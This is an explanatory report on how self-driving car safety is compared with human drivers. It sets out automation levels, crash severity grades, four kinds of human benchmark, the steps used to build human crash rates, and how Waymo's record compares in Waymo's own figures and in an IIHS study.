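# Human Drivers as the Benchmark for Self-Driving Cars: Average, Careful, and Whole-Fleet Comparisons

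## What does it mean to judge a self-driving car against a human driver?

Regulators, companies and researchers usually judge the safety of self-driving cars by comparing them with human drivers, and the result depends on which human drivers they choose. Suppose a child runs into the road from behind a parked van outside a school, and a self-driving car brakes sooner than an alert person could have but still hits the child at walking pace. The car did well compared with the alert person's reactions, but it failed by the standard of a careful driver, who would have slowed down on seeing the school.

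### What counts as self-driving

People use "self-driving" for machines that work in quite different ways. The usual way to sort them comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineering association. It defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can do the whole driving task on a sustained basis. That task covers steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to whatever turns up on it, though not choosing the destination. The scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, and the upper four levels matter here:

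- At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed at the same time, while a person watches the road and supervises throughout. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise work this way.
- At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions. The person need not supervise but must be ready to take over when the system issues a request.
- At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready. If something breaks, or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle, the system brings it to a safe state without human help. The robotaxis of Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, are at this level.
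- At Level 5 the system could drive anywhere a person could. No such vehicle exists.

Level 2 is driver assistance, and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. The level describes the feature in use, so one car can move between levels during a trip. A person using driver assistance is still the driver, even if they stop paying attention. This matters for any comparison with human drivers, because a Level 2 car's crash record reflects the combined driving of the person and the feature.

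People can still be involved at Level 4. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops because an object in its lane seems too big to drive over. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the system to carry on. The system still counts as the driver because the worker gave it information and did not steer or brake.

Every Level 3 or Level 4 system is built and permitted to run only under certain conditions, called its operational design domain, which cover roads, places, weather and hours. These can be very narrow, such as a military base in daylight at no more than 25 mph, or they can take in most of a city. A fair comparison uses human drivers under the same conditions, and the choice of place alone can change whether a system looks safer or more dangerous than they are. Massachusetts had an estimated 0.57 road deaths per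 100 million miles in 2025 and Arizona had 1.50, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). A system that matched the national rate of 1.10 would have a death rate nearly twice that of Massachusetts and about a quarter lower than that of Arizona.

### Crashes per mile, from a scrape to a death

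Comparing crash counts fairly requires dividing them by distance driven, because a company with 3,000 cars can have more crashes than a company with 30 even if its cars drive more safely. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes of their automated driving systems, but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the reports alone aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, says that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and other companies do not. Most of the evidence on driverless crash rates is therefore about Waymo.

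The comparison also depends on what counts as a crash. Until NHTSA amended its order in 2025, a driverless car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park had a reportable crash, though few people would report such a scrape to the police. US engineers grade recorded crashes on a five-level scale called KABCO, which appears in the Federal Highway Administration's *Crash Costs for Highway Safety Analysis Tool*. From least to most severe, the grades are property damage only (O), possible injury (C), suspected minor injury (B), suspected serious injury (A) and death (K). Utah Highway Safety Office's *Injury Severity Levels from Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes and Harmful Event* classes a bruise or a lump on the head as minor and a broken arm or leg as serious. An injury that someone reports but nobody can see at the scene is classed as "possible".

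Some grades of crash are far more common than others. The crash counts below come from NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), and the vehicle counts come from a summary of NHTSA's data by the National Safety Council, a safety charity. The last column divides the 3.29 trillion miles Americans drove in 2024 by the vehicle counts.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Police-reported crashes, 2024 | Vehicles in those crashes | Miles driven per vehicle in a crash |
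|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 4,467,244 | 7,815,000 | about 420,000 |
| Injury | 1,676,700 | 3,074,500 | about 1.1 million |
| Death | 36,297 | 55,620 | about 59 million |

(The last column counts vehicles because a collision between two cars is one crash but goes on two drivers' records. A robotaxi's record works the same way.)

Anyone comparing a new system with human drivers therefore faces a trade-off between measuring the most severe crashes and getting a result soon. A fleet that drives 50 million miles and is exactly as dangerous as the national average should have about 47 vehicles in injury crashes, which is enough to measure. It should have fewer than one in a fatal crash, and if fatal crashes occur independently, it has roughly a 43% chance of having none. A fleet's record of no deaths over that distance is therefore weak evidence about its safety. Minor crashes can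 be compared much sooner, but a system could plausibly avoid most of them and still have a rare, lethal fault.

NHTSA's early estimate for 2025, the latest full year available, is 36,640 deaths. Its quarterly mileages add up to about 3.32 trillion miles, which gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death for every 91 million miles. NHTSA's 10 November 2026 update, *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026 at a rate of 1.02, down from 17,175 deaths and a rate of 1.05 in the same months of 2025. The 1.02 is not comparable with the full-year 1.10 because the second half of the year is usually deadlier. In 2025 the rate was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two.

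The number of road deaths depends on which deaths are counted. NHTSA counts those within 30 days of a crash, which gave 39,254 for 2024. The National Safety Council counts those within a year and reports 42,789, or 9% more. Death rates also depend on things other than driving, such as seat-belt use. Among people killed in passenger vehicles in 2024 whose belt use is known, 48% were not wearing a seat belt. The human death rate also changes from year to year. It was 1.38 per 100 million miles in 2021, and a system with a rate 15% lower would still be worse than human drivers in 2025.

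### Four human comparators

Researchers, companies and lawyers have compared self-driving cars with four main versions of "a human driver". The comparisons are based on different measures, so a car can pass one and fail another.

| Comparator | What it counts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Crashes per mile of all human drivers on comparable roads, including drunk, tired and distracted ones | Does this system crash less than the people now driving there? |
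| Attentive-driver model | What a simulated human, never impaired and always watching the hazard, does in one particular conflict | Could an alert person have avoided this collision, or made it milder? |
| Careful and competent driver | The conduct of a skilled person who also anticipates hazards and adapts to the setting | Was the car driving as it should have been before anything went wrong? |
| Whole fleet | The harm from all the vehicles that run one system, set against the whole population of drivers they replace | What happens to total harm, and to the people who bear it, if this system takes over? |

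The average-driver benchmark includes some very bad driving. According to NHTSA, 30% of US road deaths in 2024 were in crashes where a driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more, and 29% were in crashes that involved speeding, with some deaths counted in both groups. Excluding the drunk-driving deaths but keeping total mileage the same changes the 2024 rate from one death per 84 million miles to one per 120 million. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) includes a rough estimate for unimpaired drivers of perhaps 200 million miles per death, from Philip Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University. At 2024 rates, that would require impaired drivers to account for well over half of all deaths, so impairment would have to include tiredness and distraction. With either figure, a system could have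 a lower death rate than the average driver but a higher one than a sober driver.

An attentive-driver model assumes a driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. Waymo calls its version NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on". The model estimates how that driver would have reacted once a hazard appeared in a single conflict, such as whether they would have stopped in time.

The careful and competent driver standard mostly concerns how a person drives before an emergency arises. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists ten traits of such a driver, including awareness, anticipation, patience and caution, and a person shows most of them in ordinary street driving. Legal texts tend to favour some form of this standard. It is the hardest of the four to quantify, because two good drivers may pass the same school at different speeds without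 either being wrong.

A fleet comparison covers everything one system does in every vehicle that runs it. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, an article sympathetic to the technology, makes the case at this scale: "The human driver is the control group." It points out that engineers can correct a software fault in thousands of cars at once, whereas a person who passes a stopped school bus may not learn from the mistake. But a bad update can also put the same fault into thousands of cars on the same day. This is known as a common-cause failure, and human drivers have no close equivalent.

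### Three uses of a benchmark

People use these comparators to decide whether to allow a system on the road, to assign blame for a single crash, and to set public policy. A comparator that suits one of these purposes can work badly for another.

A regulator that permits deployment is predicting how a whole system will perform. The common test is "positive risk balance", which means the system should be safer than a human-driven car. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) says this is usually stated as a lower death rate, and argues for counting injuries and perhaps property damage too. It also calls for matching the human figures to the operating conditions and checking whether pedestrians and cyclists face greater risk. A rate per mile suits this decision because the regulator is licensing millions of miles of driving, not a single manoeuvre, but the rate is known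 only after the cars have driven those miles. California gave permission without a settled comparison with human drivers. When its Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and Cruise run commercial driverless taxis in San Francisco in August 2023, one commissioner said the data for that comparison did not yet exist, as Brookings recounts. Two months later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's permit because of a series of incidents, including one in which a car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet.

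Blame concerns a single event, so averages are almost useless for assigning it. Suppose a driverless car runs a red light and hits a cyclist. Its fleet may crash half as often as people do, but a court would hardly excuse a human driver for the same thing because of twenty years of clean driving. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on representing traffic law in software, argues that the car should be compared with how one would expect a human driver to behave when carrying out the same task. That points towards the attentive-driver model or the careful and competent driver. The fit is imperfect because negligence means carelessness or inattention, which are states of a human mind, so lawyers have to translate it into something that a manufacturer or programmer did or failed to do. Hindsight can also distort the judgment. *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a Changing Lanes newsletter essay, warns that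 if people define reasonable caution only after a crash, they can always conclude that the car should have been more cautious.

Public policy is concerned with total harm, so a strict standard of conduct can be misleading. A system might fall short of a careful driver outside schools and still prevent many deaths by replacing drunk drivers at night. Changing Lanes takes the harm from delay seriously, since people, some of them impaired or exhausted, will drive the miles that the system does not. But the essay also points out that this argument would justify any system that is safer than the human average, however it behaves around children.

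Total casualties don't show who gets hurt. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that acceptable safety takes more than a lower net risk than a human driver. The complications it lists include negligence, equity and risk transfer, in which total harm falls but some group of road users faces more of it. In 2024, 22,713 people died inside passenger vehicles and 7,080 died as pedestrians. If, hypothetically, automation halved the deaths inside vehicles and raised pedestrian deaths by a fifth, about 9,900 fewer people would die each year and the national death rate would fall, even though about 1,400 more pedestrians would die.

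## How is the average human crash rate calculated for the streets a robotaxi uses?

The average-driver benchmark is the number of vehicles that people crash divided by the number of miles they drive. Nobody collects either number for just the streets a robotaxi uses. Police record crashes and highway agencies estimate traffic for their own purposes, so researchers have to assemble the rate in steps, some of which change it by a third or more.

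Waymo's published comparisons use a benchmark from *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023). Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, calculated it from public records for 2022. The table uses their San Francisco figures to show what each step does. Its last line multiplies their result by 1.38, a factor from *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024) by Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, also a Waymo team.

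| Step | Count | Miles driven (millions) | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take all crashes in police records | 5,809 crashes | 2,239 | 2.6 |
| Count vehicles instead of crashes | 9,482 vehicles | 2,239 | 4.24 |
| Keep only passenger vehicles | 8,492 vehicles | 1,932 | 4.39 |
| Keep only surface streets | 5,049 vehicles | 862 | 5.86 |
| Keep only crashes with a reported injury | 3,426 vehicles | 862 | 3.98 |
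| Add injury crashes that nobody reported | 5,015 vehicles | 862 | 5.82 |
| Reweight by where Waymo drives | | | about 8.0 |

It matters a lot whether the last two steps are sound, because a robotaxi fleet with four injury crashes per million miles would look average against a human rate of 3.98 but twice as safe as human drivers against a rate of 8.0.

### Choosing what counts as a crash

The crashes that companies report to NHTSA can't be compared directly with police records, because the two cover very different events. Until NHTSA amended its order in 2025, companies had to report even trivial scrapes. Police thresholds are higher and vary by state: $300 of damage in Arizona, $1,000 in California, and a crash bad enough to need a tow truck in Pennsylvania. The amendment added a damage threshold for less severe crashes, according to a notice in the Federal Register. NHTSA dates the change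 from 16 June 2025, so company reports from before and after that day aren't directly comparable either.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each of 2,450 company-reported crashes to the police. The answer was yes for 19% and yes or maybe for 26%. These shares are probably too low, because company narratives sometimes leave out an injury or an airbag deployment. Still, they suggest that most of the reports describe events that human drivers would settle privately or ignore. According to Waymo, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects.

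Studies that ignore this problem can produce extreme results. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) describes a 2018 study in which Banerjee and colleagues used 42 crashes in California to conclude that automated cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers. According to Scanlon and colleagues, that study did not adjust for reporting thresholds, place, vehicle type or road type. Its cars also had people behind the wheel who could take over.

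The usual remedy is to pick an outcome that both sets of records capture in much the same way:

- An injury crash is one in which anybody involved reports an injury, including a pedestrian or someone in the other car.
- An airbag crash is one in which an airbag goes off in any of the vehicles. Nobody has to decide whether it was worth mentioning.
- A serious-injury crash is one that leaves somebody with a suspected serious injury or kills them.

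Towing is a less objective measure because companies tow robotaxis even when only a sensor is damaged. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was towed.

Severe outcomes are easier to match but take longer to measure. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that if a system crashed half as often as people, researchers would need about 15 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in injury crashes, 240 million miles for serious-injury crashes and 1.45 billion for fatal ones.

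### Counting the right vehicles, roads and miles

The human crash rate must count crashed vehicles rather than crashes to be comparable with a robotaxi company's record. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, so dividing crashes by miles driven makes the human rate about 44% too low. Scanlon and colleagues found this mistake in several published comparisons.

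They then kept only passenger vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that were in traffic rather than parked. They also kept only surface streets, because robotaxis carried the public only there at the time. In San Francisco, the roads they removed had about 3.2 crashed vehicles per million miles, against 5.9 on the streets they kept, so including freeways would make human drivers look safer than they are on city streets. The filters are rough, though. In California, the team dropped every road that the state highway agency runs, including some slow city stretches.

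The same rules have to apply to the robotaxi. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was stopped in a legal parking space, because police data wouldn't include a human-driven vehicle in either situation.

The number of miles driven is the least certain part of the calculation. Agencies count traffic on a sample of roads, multiply each count by the road's length, and use models to estimate traffic on the smallest streets. Any error in the mileage also makes the crash rate wrong. If people drove 10% more miles on San Francisco's surface streets than the state estimates, their true crash rate would be 9% lower than the calculated rate.

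California's crash records are also incomplete, because police must report injury crashes to the state database but need not report property-damage crashes. Property-damage crashes accounted for only a third of the crashed vehicles recorded in San Francisco, compared with 72% in the county around Phoenix. This is another good reason to compare injury crashes rather than property-damage crashes.

### Correcting for crashes that nobody reported

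NHTSA currently estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. The estimate draws on insurance records, police data and a telephone survey, among other sources. In that survey, which NHTSA completed in 2010, people described 2,299 crashes, 697 of which they had not reported to the police.

If 32% of injury crashes are missing from the records, the recorded rate covers the other 68%, so the correction divides that rate by 0.68. For San Francisco, 3.98 ÷ 0.68 gives 5.85. (The table above has 5.82 because the researchers used 31.9% and assumed that police know about every death.) Adding 32% to the recorded rate would give 5.25, which is too low.

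The true share in any one city could easily differ from 32%. The table below shows how much this matters for two imaginary fleets, one with 1 injury crash per million miles and one with 4.5.

| Injury crashes missing from police records | Corrected human rate | Fleet at 1.0 | Fleet at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 75% lower | 13% higher |
| 15% | 4.68 | 79% lower | 4% lower |
| 32% | 5.85 | 83% lower | 23% lower |
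| 45% | 7.24 | 86% lower | 38% lower |

The assumed size of the missing share can determine whether a fleet near the human average passes or fails, but a fleet that crashes far less than people do passes whatever the share is.

Some local evidence suggests that the national underreporting rate of 32% is not too high for San Francisco. Scanlon and colleagues recount that city health officials compared hospital records with police reports and found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants, 28% of pedestrians and 33% of cyclists. People report minor injuries less often than severe ones, so the unreported share of all injuries is plausibly higher. But this evidence comes from one city, and Waymo applies the national rate everywhere it operates, while acknowledging that underreporting may differ between places.

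Waymo doesn't correct the human rates of airbag and serious-injury crashes for underreporting, because it has no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported and expects police to miss fewer severe crashes. Those human rates are therefore probably too low, which makes the robotaxi compare less favorably.

If 60% of property-damage crashes go unreported, as NHTSA estimates, San Francisco drivers have 10.5 crashes of any kind per million miles. A study that put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars implies that 84% go unreported, which raises the rate to 17.6. A study of San Francisco ride-hail drivers recorded 64.9 crashes per million miles. These human rates differ by a factor of six, so I wouldn't put much trust in any comparison of minor crashes.

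### Weighting by where the robotaxi drives

A city average mixes quiet streets with dangerous ones, in the proportions in which people drive on them. Robotaxis go where passengers want rides. Take an invented city with two districts:

| | Downtown | Suburb | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human miles | 20 million | 80 million | 100 million |
| Vehicles in injury crashes | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Human rate per million miles | 8.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
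| Robotaxi miles | 7 million | 3 million | 10 million |

The reweighted benchmark is the crash rate people would have if they split their driving between the districts in the same proportions as the robotaxis. It equals Σ(m × r) ÷ Σm, where m is the robotaxis' mileage in a district and r is the human crash rate there. In this example, it is (7 × 8.0 + 3 × 2.0) ÷ 10, or 6.2. Suppose the robotaxis had 40 injury crashes, a rate of 4.0. That is 25% above the city average but 35% below the reweighted benchmark. Only the reweighted benchmark is based on human driving on the same streets.

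Chen and colleagues reweighted the human crash rate using grid squares of about 1.27 square kilometres and 21.9 million rider-only miles. This multiplied the human injury-crash rate by 1.38 in San Francisco, 1.34 in Los Angeles and 1.19 in Phoenix, but made no clear difference to the rate for serious injuries in Los Angeles. Reweighting can also lower the human rate, which makes the comparison less favourable to the company. The multiplier was below 1 for Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco, which were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes.

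City averages are misleading, as critics say, but reweighting corrects most of the problem. Within each square, a robotaxi might still use quieter or busier streets than people do. Chen and colleagues note that coarse squares tend to pull the result back towards the plain city average. They also had no data on human mileage by weather.

The human crash rate also depends on the time of day. In San Francisco, 40.5% of Waymo's miles fell between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1% of human miles. Adjusting for time of day alone raised the human injury-crash rate by 5% and the airbag-deployment rate by 16%, though the human data were from 2016. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses a newer source of mileage data that allows matching by hour and day. Using such a benchmark over 127 million miles, Waymo (2026) estimates that 53% of the injury crashes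 it avoided would have happened between 8 pm and 4 am. People are more likely to be drunk or tired at those hours, so matching by hour represents the traffic around a robotaxi more accurately but also compares the robotaxi with human drivers who are less sober on average.

### Other human baselines

These steps produce a crash rate for everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on those streets. Waymo defends that choice by saying it measures the effect on the status quo. Other baselines suit other purposes, and most are harder to build.

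One common complaint is that robotaxis are new cars, while the human fleet includes plenty of old ones with worse brakes and fewer safety features. Swiss Re, an insurer, tested this with Waymo by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. As Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than all drivers and 86% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. For bodily injury the figures were 92% and 90%. If Waymo's property-damage claims are 12% of one baseline and 14% of the other, the newer cars' rate must be about a seventh lower than the average, and the same arithmetic gives about a fifth for bodily injury. The complaint is right about the direction, then, but newer cars account for only a small part of the gap. (People who buy new cars may also drive differently,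 so the vehicles may not explain all of even that.)

Insurance claims capture more crashes than police records, and insurers have settled rules for recording them. But these were third-party liability claims, so they include only crashes for which somebody sought compensation from the insured driver or company. This probably favours robotaxis compared with a count of all crashes, because other drivers often run into them. In the more severe rear-end crashes that Jang examined in the November paper, automated vehicles struck another vehicle only about an eighth as often as they were struck, whereas human drivers did each equally often.

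Ride-hail drivers do a job much closer to a robotaxi's. The University of Michigan's transportation institute, with General Motors and Virginia Tech, studied 5.6 million miles of their driving and found 64.9 crashes per million miles. Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, used this rate as its main benchmark. Such a high rate makes a robotaxi look much better by comparison, but it doesn't necessarily mean that ride-hail drivers are bad at driving. The study combined vehicle data with insurance information, and Scanlon and colleagues could not tell how minor a contact it counted as a crash. It also covered too few miles to measure severe crashes. At San Francisco's average rate, fewer than two vehicles would be in serious-injury crashes over 5.6 million miles.

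Excluding trips by impaired drivers lowers the human crash rate, which makes the benchmark harder for a robotaxi to beat. NHTSA attributes 14,219 deaths and 497,000 injuries in 2019 to crashes involving alcohol. That is 39% of the 36,500 deaths but only 11% of the 4.5 million injuries in the totals that the Colorado Department of Transportation republished. A sober-driver benchmark would therefore be much stricter for deaths and only slightly stricter for injuries.

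A crash rate that excludes impaired drivers has to leave out their miles as well as their crashes, and nobody knows how many miles they drive. If they drove 1% of all miles, excluding alcohol would lower the injury rate by about 10%. If they drove 5%, it would lower the rate by about 6%. Waymo says it doesn't publish such a rate because this mileage is unknown. Its model of a single attentive driver doesn't need the mileage because it simulates individual conflicts.

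### The RAVE checklist

Two honest teams could publish quite different results from the same crashes because there are so many choices to make. In January 2024, researchers from companies, insurers and universities met in Washington to agree on good practice. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) sets out the result. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. People from Waymo, Cruise, Swiss Re and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety were among those who wrote it.

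The group makes fifteen recommendations, five each on the quality of the analysis, its transparency and its interpretation. Much of the advice on quality is about matching crashes and miles as described above. Where researchers can't remove a bias, the group advises them to run the analysis several ways, for example with and without the underreporting correction to the human injury rate, or to err against the robotaxi. It also recommends that researchers describe the fleet, cite every data source and document their steps well enough for someone else to repeat them.

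The group considers "is this system safer than human drivers?" too broad a research question because it doesn't specify an outcome, place or comparison group. It also warns against assuming that a drop in minor crashes means an equal drop in deaths. It prefers crashes per mile to miles per crash because equal gains in miles per crash can reflect different reductions in crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while going from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by only a quarter.

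The checklist helps catch arithmetic errors and undisclosed choices, but it doesn't determine which human drivers to use as the benchmark. Several items also require judgment, such as whether the researchers were cautious enough, and Waymo assessed its own compliance.

### Empty cars, missing freeways and home-made benchmarks

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so their crashes can injure fewer people than those of human-driven cars, which always carry at least a driver. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Among crashes above a severity threshold, someone was hurt in 66% of those involving human-driven vehicles and 28% of those involving driverless ones. The driverless figure was 44% when the car had a passenger, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap.

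This objection is serious but easy to overstate. Jang's figure measures how often a crash hurts someone, not how many crashes happen per mile, so it doesn't follow that 42% of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes comes from empty seats. It also rests on only 167 driverless crashes, and trips with passengers may use different roads at different hours than empty ones. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard. Its airbag crashes are down by about as much as its injury crashes. I find this fairly convincing evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the result, though the injury figures alone can't separate better driving from fewer people to hurt.

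Researchers can fairly leave out freeways if they exclude them from both the robotaxi and the human data. Mixing road types can distort the comparison. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examined a claim that one group of vehicles crashed 43% less than another with less automation, and found that the difference shrank to 10% after controlling for freeway driving. However, a surface-street result provides no evidence about freeways, where crashes are rarer per mile but speeds are higher. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues have now built human benchmarks for freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, but Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison.

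Waymo's own staff built most of the benchmarks in this section, and both of their largest adjustments usually raise the human rate, which favours Waymo in the comparison. Waymo replies that the methods have passed peer review and the inputs are public. It publishes human crashes, human miles and its own miles for each grid square, so a sceptic can undo the reweighting or replace the 32% with another number. Waymo also says that it publishes benchmarks before it has driven enough miles to test itself against them, which makes it harder to choose a flattering benchmark afterwards. It has done so for deaths. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers the 50 largest US urban areas, and Waymo has yet to publish a separate comparison of fatal crashes. Outsiders can recalculate the human crash rate from public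 records, but they still rely on Waymo for the robotaxi's mileage.

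## Do driverless cars crash less than the average human driver?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same city streets, and outside researchers using a different method have reached the same conclusion. The evidence about deaths is much weaker. No other major operator publishes enough data to calculate a comparable rate.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

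Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026: about 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo announced the crash results for those miles on 24 September, and they were still its latest in late November. They cover every crash in which something touched a Waymo in traffic, whoever caused it.

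| Worst outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | about 182 | about 1,023 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | about 80 | about 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | about 3 | about 58 |

(The crash counts follow from Waymo's mileage, rates and percentages.)

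Correcting for unreported human crashes changes the injury result only slightly. Without the correction, the human benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate is 74% below it instead of 82%.

The serious-injury result is based on only about three Waymo crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious, and it marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get one in time. If three of those unknown crashes involved serious injuries, the count would double to about six, which is still about 90% fewer than the 58 expected from human drivers.

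Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of that variation comes from differences in the human crash rate, which ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate varies less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles.

Waymo's advantage has held steady as its fleet has grown. A Waymo team found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the company reported 82% fewer at the end of 2025. Waymo (2026) reported the same figure for 220 million miles through March, in a comparison that by then included Atlanta.

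### A study from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, released its own estimate in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed the robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to police. They left the human police records as they were, without adding the crashes that people fail to report.

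The three researchers began with 1,692 company reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents after duplicates were merged. They dropped incidents that happened off public roads, that happened while a person was driving, or that weren't real crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. That left 736 crashes. They coded the written descriptions, settled disagreements by discussion, and judged that a person would have reported 80 of the crashes to the police and might have reported another 79. They counted all 159, so the doubtful cases raised the robotaxis' crash count.

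Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. These cars had driven about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles. People in the same urban areas drove about 222 billion miles and had 4.06 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
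|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure is too imprecise to be of much use, because two crashes in 555,000 miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere between 0.4 and 13 per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

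The study isn't fully independent, because the researchers took Waymo's mileage from the company and judged severity from descriptions the operators wrote. They checked their judgments against police involvement, which the federal reports mentioned for 68% of the crashes they had coded as reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. This suggests that their coding was sensible and, if anything, counted more robotaxi crashes than the police would have recorded.

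### Why San Francisco shows both 35% and 90%

The IIHS researchers found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different outcomes over different years against different human drivers.

| Comparison in San Francisco | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all police-reportable crashes, 2022–2024 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
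| IIHS, injury crashes only, 2022–2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |
| Waymo, injury crashes to June 2026, no correction for underreporting | 0.67 | 4.56 | 85% lower |
| Waymo, injury crashes to June 2026, as published | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |

The choice of outcome explains most of the gap. In the IIHS data, the reduction rises from 35% to 76% when only injury crashes are counted. When injury crashes are excluded, Waymo looks slightly worse than human drivers, with about 1.25 crashes per million miles against 1.12. But California's records lack a large share of human property-damage crashes. In the same study, drivers in Phoenix had nearly three times as many non-injury crashes per mile as drivers around San Francisco. Arizona's lower damage threshold explains some of that difference, but driving habits are unlikely to explain the rest.

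The human benchmarks differ even more than the results do. The IIHS team used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo then drove mostly within the city. Their human injury rate was 1.27 per million miles. For surface streets in the city alone, the Waymo team calculated a 2022 rate of 3.98 before any reweighting or correction. Choosing the region instead of the city therefore cuts the human rate by about two-thirds. Waymo's current benchmark of 6.71 also includes reweighting and the correction for unreported crashes.

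The periods barely overlap, since about four-fifths of Waymo's Bay Area miles came after the IIHS study ended. The official human mileage for the area also jumped by 29% in 2024 while recorded crashes fell slightly, and Teoh and colleagues suspected an error or a change in reporting. If human mileage had stayed flat that year, their 35% figure would have been about 41%.

For injury crashes, the true reduction in San Francisco is probably much closer to 90% than to 35%, because the city's own streets are the better comparison. For minor crashes, the records are too incomplete for a reliable estimate.

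### Which crashes Waymo avoids

A crash rate that doesn't account for fault combines a robotaxi's mistakes with other people's. Sorting crashes by type helps separate them. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues did this for Waymo's first 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Collisions of this type still account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes Waymo estimates it has avoided.

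| Type of injury crash, to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% lower |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
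| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% lower |
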